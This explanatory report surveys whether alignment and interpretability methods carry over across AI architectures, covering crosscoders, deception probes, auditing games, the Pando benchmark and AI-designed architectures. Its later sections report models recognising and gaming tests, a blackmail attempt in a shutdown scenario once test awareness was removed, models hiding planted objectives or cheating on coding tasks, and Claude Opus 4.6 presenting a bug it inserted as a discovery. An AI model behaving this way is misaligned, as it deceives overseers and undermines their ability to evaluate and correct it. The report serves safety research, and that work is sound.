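Researchers can also compare two models by training a single sparse autoencoder, called a crosscoder, on both. It encodes the two models' activations as one list of features and reconstructs each model's activations from that list. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model and let both models use the rest. They used the shared features to translate a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-8B, and Qwen became sycophantic in a way very similar to Llama.

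The reserved features revealed differences that an auditor might not have thought to test for. One in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controlled claims of American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. These differences are more likely to come from training than from architecture. Models from different developers would have some features that others lack even if architecture made no difference.

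Autoencoder labels may transfer in a similar way. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a labelled dictionary for Gemma 2 and several other models, including GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. A search for the label "chess-related terminology" then found parts of Llama that respond to chess notation. The researchers estimate that this method makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper.

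In this literature, "cross-architecture" usually means across different families of transformers. All 11 models in Armstrong and colleagues' study are transformers, as are Syed's four, those in the crosscoder study and those in *Atlas-Alignment*. They differ in size, training data and design details, but all combine softmax attention with a single residual stream. The successful transfers show that developers who build similar models get similar representations, but not that a refusal direction from Llama would work in Mamba. Researchers could test that with the existing method, which needs only activation vectors from two models run on the same prompts.

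## Is research wasted when the architecture it studied is replaced?

Nobody can run experiments on an architecture that doesn't exist yet, so a researcher deciding whether to study attention heads must rely partly on general arguments about what lasts when a technology changes. Alignment researchers were making such arguments years before anyone tried a probe on Mamba.

The case for generality has three steps:

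1. The design of AI systems will change substantially before the most dangerous ones exist.
2. Most research on current systems depends on features that the change would remove.
3. Researchers can recognise in advance some work that doesn't depend on those features, and should favour it.

### How soon the design will change

In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth expected the next paradigm within five years. In the previous ten years, the field had moved from image classifiers to image generators and then to transformers and language models. He thought that even if transformers led all the way to human-level AI, major shifts would happen along the way, and researchers would probably have to throw out work narrowly adapted to the current paradigm.

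His five years end in 2027, and so far he looks about half right. Developers have replaced many parts of the transformer, but no rival has displaced it. One of the largest shifts, using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length in text, did not require a new architecture. It still changed what alignment researchers study, because it gave them long chains of thought to monitor.

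A paradigm is also broader than an architecture. Developers train language models by gradient descent, give them a fixed number of weights, and mostly leave those weights unchanged once the model is in use. Machine learning researchers were already questioning each of these practices in 2018, and all three are still standard. Replacing attention with Mamba's recurrent state would change none of them. Someone can therefore expect attention heads to disappear soon and still think it safe to assume that models will be trained by gradient descent for a long time.

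### Horses, cars and obsolete solutions

A change of technology can make sensible work irrelevant. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 horses. Their manure attracted flies that spread typhoid, so a city planner had good reason to work on removing it. Then cars replaced the horses, and the manure problem disappeared. Collisions were still a danger, but protecting people from cars takes different measures from stopping runaway horses. Alignment researchers could likewise be working on a problem that later systems won't have, or on a solution that won't work on those systems.

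New Yorkers needed clean streets for as long as they had horses, and current models need safety work for as long as people use them. Some ways of managing horse traffic also carried over to cars. The rule that traffic keeps to one side of the road is older than the car, and London tried a traffic signal on horse-drawn traffic in 1868. Like collisions and unlike manure, misalignment could remain a problem after the technology is replaced, because any system that learns its behaviour from training, whatever its architecture, could end up pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

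Whether a solution survives a change of architecture depends on what it assumes. The essay *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) suggests that a new architecture could put alignment researchers "back at square one". They couldn't monitor a chain of thought in a model that doesn't use language, and current interpretability methods might not apply to it. Probes and steering vectors already work to a useful degree on recurrent models, so this view is too pessimistic about them. It would be more accurate for a system with no neural network at all, but the essay considers such a system unlikely.

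Much alignment research assumes only that the system learns, and some assumes even less. AI control, for example, aims to prevent damage even if a system is misaligned, and much of it assumes little more than that the AI is a program running on a computer.

The important change might also happen outside the network. Future AI systems may consist of many models joined by ordinary software, and detailed knowledge of one model could then be about as useful as knowledge of 1960s transistors is for preventing cyberattacks. The 2025 essay gives a real example in which attackers split an espionage campaign into small tasks that looked harmless and had Anthropic's model Claude carry them out. Studying Claude's attention heads would not have prevented this, because Claude did the tasks without seeing their overall purpose.

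But people can read the software they write. An aim that nobody intended is more likely to arise inside the learned components, which interpretability researchers study. This is a good reply when the worry is a model with aims of its own, but not when people supply the harmful aim, as they did in the espionage campaign.

### Noether's theorem and the search for lasting principles

Even if much current work will become obsolete, researchers can act on this only if they can tell which work will last. Wentworth takes Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries, as his model. Momentum is conserved because the laws of physics would stay the same if the whole universe moved a metre to the left, and energy is conserved because they stay the same over time.

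Noether's proof covered only the kind of equations used in classical physics, but the link between symmetry and conservation also holds in quantum mechanics, where Wentworth thinks it is arguably simpler. Such principles also helped physicists find quantum mechanics by narrowing down the possible laws.

In his work on abstraction, Wentworth proved that information sent over a long enough distance is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. He expects some version of this result to survive even if researchers later define "information" and "distance" differently. He looks for simplicity and generality to recognise principles likely to last, and otherwise trusts his instincts.

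These tests are weak because we know with hindsight that Noether's principle survived. Galilean relativity, which implies that velocities add up, was also simple and general, but Wentworth himself cites it as an assumption physicists had to abandon. A physicist in 1900 who favoured simple, general principles would have expected Galilean relativity to last.

Noether's example also gives some support to studying current systems in depth, since she found a lasting principle by proving a theorem about the physics of her time. Wentworth doesn't recommend abandoning current systems either. He thinks he knows too little to guess the next paradigm, so he works within his present framework and looks for results that should outlast it. A researcher studying attention heads could do the same, as long as she asked which of her results depended on them.

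The advice also depends on how much time is left. Wentworth worked at startups that typically had about two years to show results, while most of their code lasted only about one. He concluded that they should spend the first year on things that would outlast the code, such as knowledge about their users. A company that must show growth within six months should use what it has. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher who expects dangerous systems before the next change of architecture has little reason to prepare for that change.

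### From image networks to transformers

The best historical test came around 2021, when Chris Olah's group switched from studying an image classifier to studying transformers. The group had studied the classifier, InceptionV1, at OpenAI. *Zoom In* (2020), its introduction to that work, already set out the ideas of features, circuits and universality. Olah then helped found Anthropic, where he and his colleagues did the transformer work.

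Wentworth saw this as a warning. He wrote that the group had "restarted from roughly square zero" and would probably have to do so again at the next shift. One reader replied that the group had progressed quickly on transformers, probably because skills and ideas such as circuits and universality had carried over. The papers from the two periods partly support both views.

In image networks, the researchers worked out what individual neurons responded to and how the weights between them produced those responses. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said they understood some parts well enough to write the weights by hand. A transformer's neurons are in its MLPs, which hold about two thirds of its weights, so they were the natural place to try the same approach.

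It mostly failed. Elhage and colleagues had some success with neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings, but they found other neurons much harder to interpret. So they concentrated on attention heads, which were unlike anything in an image network. They wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models.

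They did find a mathematical connection between the two designs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring positions using fixed weights. In one dimension, the output at position t is

yₜ = the sum over offsets v of Wᵥxₜ₊ᵥ,

where x is the input and Wᵥ is the weight matrix for one offset, such as −1 for the previous position. A layer of attention heads computes

yₜ = the sum over heads j of Wⱼ · (the sum over positions i of aⱼₜᵢxᵢ),

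where aⱼₜᵢ is head j's attention weight and Wⱼ is its output-value product. Suppose each head always puts all its attention on one fixed offset. The inner sum then reduces to xₜ₊ᵥ, and the two formulas are the same. A convolution is therefore a special case of attention in which the heads ignore content when they choose where to read. Researchers could still read off the weights between two neurons as they had in image networks, with heads in place of relative positions, but they also had to work out where each head reads.

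The most lasting concept from the image work was superposition. Researchers had found neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Superposition is a possible explanation, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many of them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the group's papers, lists a study of superposition in toy models from September 2022. In May 2023, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described superposition as the challenge the group was particularly trying to resolve.

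That October, the group used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported significant evidence of superposition in attention as well, though they described the work as preliminary.

| In the image work | In the transformer work |
|---|---|
| Features | Kept, often as directions spread across many neurons |
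| Circuits | Kept, with attention heads among the components |
| Universality | Kept as a hypothesis |
| Superposition | Kept, and became a central problem |
| Neuron-by-neuron analysis | Mostly failed |
| Particular circuits, such as those for detecting curves | No direct use for text |

Wentworth was therefore right about the findings and largely right about the methods, but the concepts carried over well. The image series ended in April 2021, and the group still needed another two and a half years to extract features from even a one-layer transformer. It also had to build new tools in that time, and nobody knows how long a team without experience of image networks would have taken.

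The sparse autoencoder also complicates the case for starting with general methods. It depends little on the architecture, and researchers have since used it on Mamba and diffusion models. But Olah's group turned to it because they had studied transformers closely enough to learn why neuron-by-neuron analysis failed.

An example in Olah's interview suggests that findings about simple features are more likely to last than findings about abstract ones. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, had early layers much like those of other vision models, but its late layers contained neurons unlike any the group had seen before. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and words for yellow things, such as "lemon". The change in training task left simple features much as they were but produced new abstract ones, and the features that matter most for alignment,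 such as deception, are abstract.

### The first language model and the second

The argument for depth is that understanding a language model for the first time may be much harder than doing it again, just as the first alien mind would be harder to understand than the second. Nobody can write a program by hand that speaks fluent English, or explain how even GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, does it. If the first case is much harder, it doesn't matter much that a method works only on transformers, because researchers who used it to understand one system with advanced language would know much better what to look for in the next. Success on image networks doesn't count as the first case, because those networks are far less capable.

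People who hold this view may still prefer general methods because, if universality holds, a method that doesn't refer to attention heads is more likely to have found the algorithm itself rather than a detail of how a transformer runs it. So they treat generality as weak evidence that a method is sound, but don't require it.

The experiments on other architectures give this argument some support. The transformer's induction circuit was a good guide to the steps in Mamba's, but earlier accounts of retrieval in transformers would have been a poor guide to retrieval in Qwen3.5. Each case involves only one small task, though, and no one yet knows whether understanding one whole language model would make the next easier to understand.

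A related suggestion is that researchers may need to understand only one model at each level of capability, as long as they can make a good enough case for using that one. If several developers have models about as capable as GPT-4, it would be enough to understand one of them and deploy it in place of the others. The architecture would then matter little, since a developer could choose whichever is easiest to study.

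However, this works only if developers agree to use the model that researchers understand. As *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* points out, most alignment techniques are optional, and other developers may skip or even undo them. Researchers also have to understand the model before it is out of date. In the 2021 interview, Olah said that the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many.

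*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) concludes that circuits found in small transformers can be informative about larger ones and about longer training runs, and calls for tests on more complex circuits. But the lookup circuit in Qwen3.5 changed between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions, so findings from a small model don't always carry over to a larger one.

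A more basic objection is that researchers may never understand the first system well enough. Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, now thinks the field's most ambitious aim is probably dead. He doesn't see a way to reach a deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. If he is right, studying one architecture in depth won't deliver its largest promised benefit. Partial understanding might still carry over to a new architecture, as it did from image networks, but it would justify a smaller investment.

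### Prosaic alignment

Another argument for studying current systems is that they may lead directly to the most dangerous ones. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed working on "prosaic" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought developers would most likely train such a system by reinforcement learning, and that nobody had a workable method for making it pursue human values.

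He gave the example of a company run entirely by software trained to maximise profit. It might outcompete human organisations by making cheaper products, but also by influencing government policy or by extortion. Anyone who thinks developers could build this with known techniques has a reason to start on the problem now rather than wait for a new theory of intelligence.

Developments in the decade since have mostly supported Christiano's assumption. The most capable systems are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of data and then improve with reinforcement learning. Timing is another reason to prepare for the prosaic case. If known techniques are enough for human-level AI, dangerous systems will probably arrive sooner, leaving researchers less time to prepare. If a new paradigm is needed, researchers may have longer and can study the new systems as they appear. This reasoning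 is weaker if the new paradigm arrives suddenly, which is more likely if AI systems do much of the research.

Christiano's argument, written a year before the transformer appeared, supports research that assumes neural networks and reinforcement learning, but it gives no particular reason to study attention heads. A researcher could accept all of it and still use only methods that also work on Mamba.

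### Rerunning the experiments on a different kind of system

A more modest defence of current research is that researchers can rerun their experiments when a different kind of system arrives. This doesn't require future systems to resemble language models or today's results to remain true. Researchers would need to be able to train the new system to do specific things, and its abilities would have to be not too far beyond those of humans. The system could still be very unlike today's models. For example, it might gain most of its abilities by updating a memory while its weights stayed fixed, or learn to pursue goals before it learned much about the world.

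In an existing experiment called an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another team, which doesn't know the objective, tries to discover it. The techniques that worked on a language model might fail on a new system, but teams could play the same game to find out which techniques work on it.

Another experiment tests whether a model that learns to cheat in one setting also misbehaves elsewhere. Anthropic found that steps to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, also reduced deception and sabotage. This result may not hold for every future system, but it would be worth testing in any that learns from rewards.

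The software for running behavioural tests would need little or no change for a new architecture. Researchers could also try to identify a few active components at a time, as they do with sparse autoencoders. People who expect this to work offer three reasons: a system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, people can follow a few components more easily than thousands, and different systems may represent the world in similar ways. The first and third are reasons to expect that a new system will have such components, but the second shows only that they would be convenient.

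Some people who think this research would not be wasted looked through recent alignment papers and judged that most of the studies could be repeated on a different kind of system. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest exception. Their judgement is an informal impression rather than a count, but it seems plausible for behavioural experiments. The people who ran the original studies would also bring their skills with them, much as Olah's group did.

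### When a new system generalises differently

Rerunning a test on a new architecture can produce a result that no longer means the same thing. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users, because models that give certain answers also flatter people in practice. Researchers could give a new system the same questionnaire and score its answers the same way. But if those answers had little to do with how the system behaved elsewhere, a good score would be no reassurance that it doesn't flatter users.

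Experiments with planted faults have the same weakness. Researchers already worry that a fault they train into a language model may differ from one that would arise on its own. A different learning process could make that difference larger or smaller. Either way, a clear result about a planted fault would give researchers little idea how far it applies to natural ones.

Some current techniques may also depend on fortunate features of language models. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that these models learn to speak, and absorb a great deal about human values, long before they are capable enough to take over. Researchers can therefore talk to them and ask for their help during alignment work. They could not do this with a system that became good at pursuing goals before it learned language. Such a system might also be better at recognising tests, and could behave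 well only during them.

If different systems learn similar representations of the world, they may also generalise in similar ways. But the evidence for similar representations comes mainly from language models trained on similar text, so it is weakest for systems least like those models. Researchers would have to check each important test against a new system's behaviour before trusting its scores, and that takes much longer than running the test. A team that gets only a few weeks with a system before its release might have time to rerun every test but not to find out which scores still predict the system's behaviour.

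## Do the more general methods reveal as much about alignment?

A method that works on every architecture is a poor investment if it misses what alignment researchers need to know. The most direct comparison so far tested how well an AI auditor could predict a model's answers using different tools. A tool for tracing circuits in transformers did no better than simply sampling the model's answers, while gradients, which almost any network provides, helped a little. Explaining a model's answers may still require tools that look deeper into the model. In other studies, the useful findings have mostly depended on access to a model's internals, but rarely on features unique to transformers.

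### Predicting decisions made by a hidden rule

The comparison comes from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether interpretability tools help when a model won't explain itself honestly. Earlier tests often left this unclear because a tool might get credit for answers the auditor could have learned by asking the model.

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small transformer from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The decisions include whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition, and the rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third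 learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and a third learned no explanation.

GPT-5.1 played the auditor. It saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on the same inputs, and wrote down its best guess at the rule. A second language model applied that guess to 90 new inputs. The scores are the percentage of the hidden-rule model's answers that this procedure predicted correctly:

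| Tool | What the auditor sees besides the ten answers | Needed from the design | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | Nothing | Inputs and outputs | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking why | How the model continues "yes, because" | Inputs and outputs | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | How strongly each field affects the answer | A differentiable model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
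| Relevance patching | The same, from corrected gradients | A differentiable model and rules for its layers | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | Words decoded at each layer | Layers that add to one stream | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that affect the answer, with labels | An activation vector | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracer | A graph of features leading to the answer | Transformer layers | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

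Asking models to explain their behavior worked best on those that gave truthful explanations and worst on those that gave false ones. In the other two groups, only gradients and relevance patching reliably beat sampling, by 2.6 to 4.7 points. The 90% margins of error are about two points either way, so the lead is less certain for plain gradients than for relevance patching.

The ranking was similar in all three scenarios. On models without explanations, relevance patching and gradients scored between 76% and 81%, the circuit tracer between 71% and 76%, and sampling between 74% and 77%. These ranges overlap because some scenarios were easier than others. Within each scenario, the circuit tracer scored 1 to 2.5 percentage points below sampling.

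Relevance patching is less general than it looks, because it is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which needed new rules before it worked well on Mamba. Plain gradients need no such rules, and on models without explanations they gave about 60% of relevance patching's gain.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information the tool provides about the model's answer beyond what the auditor already has. If a truthful explanation has already revealed the rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

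Because the researchers had planted the rules, they could also check why most tools failed. Whether the rule used a field explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores for fields, beyond what the field's name and value explained. It explained at most about 2% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder feature for car brands, for instance, is active when the input mentions a brand, even if the brand has no effect on the decision.

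This analysis left out the circuit tracer. Its output was so large that the researchers had to filter and cut it to about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.1 to read. The trace may have lacked the relevant information, or GPT-5.1 may have failed to find it. A specialist working on one circuit for weeks might do better. So the result counts against circuit tracing as an automatic aid to auditors, but it is weaker evidence about what researchers can learn from circuits.

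Even the gradient tools helped only modestly. With relevance patching, the auditor was much better at naming the right fields but still often got the thresholds wrong. On rules that used four fields, accuracy was only 61%, compared with 57% for sampling. On models with false explanations, a program with no access to the internals scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching's 78.7%. The program generated 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers and took a vote among them. It had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree. Still, an auditor may be able to get some of the benefit of internals from a better analysis of outputs.

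### When a model recognises a test

Real auditors have a harder problem than Pando's, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in late 2025, describes this happening with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

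*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment with a blackmail scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that reveal an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down that day. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later. They removed the directions for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the model's activations.

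The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

A tester who read only the model's reasoning would have known that something was wrong, because the model called the scenario a test in most runs. She wouldn't have known what the model would do if it took the scenario to be real. She also can't count on the model to mention that it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, find that models' internal representations of being tested can differ from what the models write about it and from how they respond to steering. In the Olmo models they studied, evaluation awareness was present before any assistant training.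 It grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable, while the effects of steering kept growing at each later stage.

Neither intervention directly shows how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in ordinary use, because the 7% and 8% rates come from an altered model. Removing the direction for "fictional" might also affect more than the model's ability to recognize tests. But the interventions revealed a possible failure that the standard tests had missed, and neither required anything specific to transformers.

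### Deception probes outside their training data

If a model's answers can't be trusted, a probe for deception might help. Researchers usually train one on pairs of identical statements, one made when the model is told to be honest and the other when it is told to deceive. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training examples but worse than chance on other data.

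*Rift* (2026) shows how a perfect score can mislead. A probe trained on a 1.5-billion-weight model's lies about history scored an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt proposing a game of fiction, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than the lying.

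Other researchers have found that much depends on the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mostly in what they were trained on. For example, a truth probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in a chat. Some probes that their developers present as deception detectors are effectively lie detectors, which matters because a model can deceive someone without saying anything false.

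Better data may fix part of the problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes for Google's Gemma 3 models on deceptive text in a wider range of styles. The probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, for both the 4-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight models. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data rather than from a fundamental limit of the architecture.

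But a new style is a smaller change than a new type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe improved AUC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they chose a suitable probe for each type of deception. They chose those probes with hindsight, though further tests on synthetic data suggest the gain is achievable when the type is known in advance. An auditor who doesn't know which type of deception to look for can't choose a probe to match it.

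Purely behavioural detectors have a different weakness. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that the best overall detector in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests, was another language model that read the transcript. It could not detect one set of lies in which the truth depends on what the lying model knows. In a more recent competition's track for methods with access to internals, the winner on the held-out data used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

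All these failures occurred on transformers, the architecture researchers developed the probes for. We can therefore infer little about a probe's reliability from whether it can be used on other architectures. Understanding attention heads better would not by itself give researchers more varied examples of deception.

### Planted objectives and unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for looking further inside a model. Their lens averages derivatives over many positions and 1,000 prompts, and it includes effects on later tokens:

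J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer l, token t), for t′ ≥ t.

The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model is generally disposed to mention from those it happens to mention in one context. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples of a concept.

They tried the lens on a model that Marks and colleagues built for an auditing game in 2025. The model had learned to please flawed reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 as the model began to answer, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The two words never appeared in a comparison model without the aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model.

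A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens ranked words such as "fake" and "secretly" highly, but only in versions of the model from the misaligned line of training. The signal was already strong after the model was trained on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat on a large share of tasks. So the lens may partly have detected the model's knowledge about cheating rather than a tendency to cheat. In both tests, the researchers also knew which words to look for.

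They had no planted answer when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in a large codebase, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. The word "panic" ranked highly when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. The Opus 4.5 system card discusses a case in which an auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic and the model left them out of its answer. A reader of the transcript might have suspected a cover-up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

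None of these findings relied on attention heads. The lens does rely on a residual stream, and researchers have had to refit it for each pass of a looped model. In one transformer-specific part of the study, the researchers found a small set of attention heads that copy the lens's directions from one token to later ones. When they switched off 1% of the heads in the relevant layers, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. This helps explain how a concept reaches later tokens in a transformer, but researchers would have to look for a different mechanism in Mamba.

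The lens's directions also seem to influence honesty. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. Its dishonesty score on *uninterrupted* tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means openly presenting a fabrication as real. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. This is good evidence that the model used what the lens was reading, which high probe accuracy alone doesn't show.

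The lens names only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and some of its readings make no sense to anyone. More seriously, the researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through these representations, so the lens could miss it. Detecting it could require the kind of circuit analysis that is hardest to port to other architectures.

It is also unclear how well success in auditing games predicts success on real faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results on planted behaviours can vary a lot with how the experimenters trained the model. *AuditBench* (2026) measures how often an AI investigator identifies a hidden behaviour when given different tools, some of which use the model's internals and some only prompts. Zhong and colleagues say that *AuditBench* reveals a gap between finding evidence and drawing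 the right conclusion from it. Tools that use internals therefore need an auditor who can make use of what they show.

### Google DeepMind's turn to simpler methods

The strongest doubts about complex tools have come from people who built them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team cut back its fundamental research on autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives matched autoencoders at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

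By the end of the year, the DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that in 2024 the team had spent too long reducing its autoencoders' reconstruction error without knowing how small an error would be useful. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task connected to safety and trying simple methods first: prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought. In Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader cites the steering of Sonnet 4.5, where a simple method worked better than complex ones.

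The team compared a simple method with a complicated one, and a sparse autoencoder depends no more on the architecture than a probe does. So the result doesn't favor architecture-general methods, even though those four depend relatively little on the architecture. The comparison didn't test whether attention heads are worth studying. The team also says that ambitious research need not stop.

Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, so researchers who demand a clear path to impact may miss the most important discoveries. Others answered that most progress comes from smaller steps, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

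*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability methods require extra work to study internals, but their users judge them against methods that don't. Research then survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it produces understanding. This worry is fair for tasks with a known target, which favour probes over sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody expected.

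The objection doesn't excuse researchers from testing their methods. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it improves, and they cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than interpretability methods do. They also argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. That is a good reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't settle how much of what researchers find there should be described in terms of attention heads.

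### Checking a general method against a known answer

Detailed knowledge of one model can make general methods more trustworthy, because researchers can test a method where they already know the answer. In one Pando model, the hidden rule was to buy any used car. Relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, but it also gave the price 6.82, even though the price made no difference. An auditor who didn't know the rule might have thought both mattered.

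With a planted rule, researchers know what a model decides but not how it decides. To know that, they need a circuit that somebody has already worked out. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect when a transformer is about to repeat an earlier pattern, such as following a second "Vera" with "Lindqvist". The probe might detect only that a name has occurred twice. The induction circuit needs two attention heads, so she can check by switching off the first. The model then stops completing the pattern, and a good probe should stop predicting that it will. If the probe's score stays high, it is detecting the repeated name. *Rift*'s probe may have made the same kind of mistake with its game of fiction, but researchers can't check this way because nobody has worked out a circuit for deception.

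General methods can also show where a detailed study should begin. Gurnee and colleagues first used the lens to find a set of directions that mattered, then looked for the heads that carried them. If they had started with the heads, they would have had to search the whole model without knowing what to look for.

A method that passes such a check on a transformer still has to pass it on a new architecture. Pando's procedure would be easy to repeat, because it needs only a model that researchers can fine-tune and a rule they choose. Running it on Mamba would show whether the relevance rules derived for that architecture identify the right fields as well as relevance patching does on Gemma.

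## What changes when AI systems design their successors?

Until recently, people designed every architecture that alignment researchers studied. AI agents can now propose a design, write its code and test it. If they come to do most of this work, each model may help build its successor, and alignment researchers will have to prepare for designs that no person chose. Agents may also do much of the alignment research.

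### What AI agents have designed so far

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models try to improve DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. One agent proposes a change and writes the code, another trains a small model with it, and a third analyses the result to inform the next attempt. The system trained 1,773 designs with 20 million weights each. The researchers tested about 150 of the best at 340 million weights, kept 105, and trained five of those at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

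The best of the five designs averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba-2. The weakest beat DeltaNet by less than 0.1 points. Gaps this small are hard to interpret, because Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below it in the same comparison, mostly due to one set of yes-or-no questions. All five also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory.

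Most of the designs recombined known parts, such as gates and convolutions. A language model classified the ideas in the 105 successful designs, tracing 49% to human papers and 45% to the system's own earlier experiments, and judging 7% original. The forum post *ASI-ARCH does this hold up* calls the system "a very fast, very expensive grad-student simulator", which seems about right.

No independent group appears to have replicated the result. Xu and colleagues reran a shortened search twice with a different language model and saw similar progress, but they didn't repeat the tests at 1.3 billion weights. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so it probably describes the same search.

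In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used much stronger agents. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra backgrounds in different scientific fields and 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2. The agents' best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector c to the layer's state matrix S. Leaving out some details, the layer's output for a query q is

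o = c + Sᵀq.

The vector c contributes the same information for every query, and the matrix S adds the information that depends on the query. When a new token arrives, the layer corrects c first, then updates S to fit only the error that remains.

Liu and colleagues trained both designs with the same amount of computation at two sizes:

| Test | Size of model | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
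|---|---|---|---|
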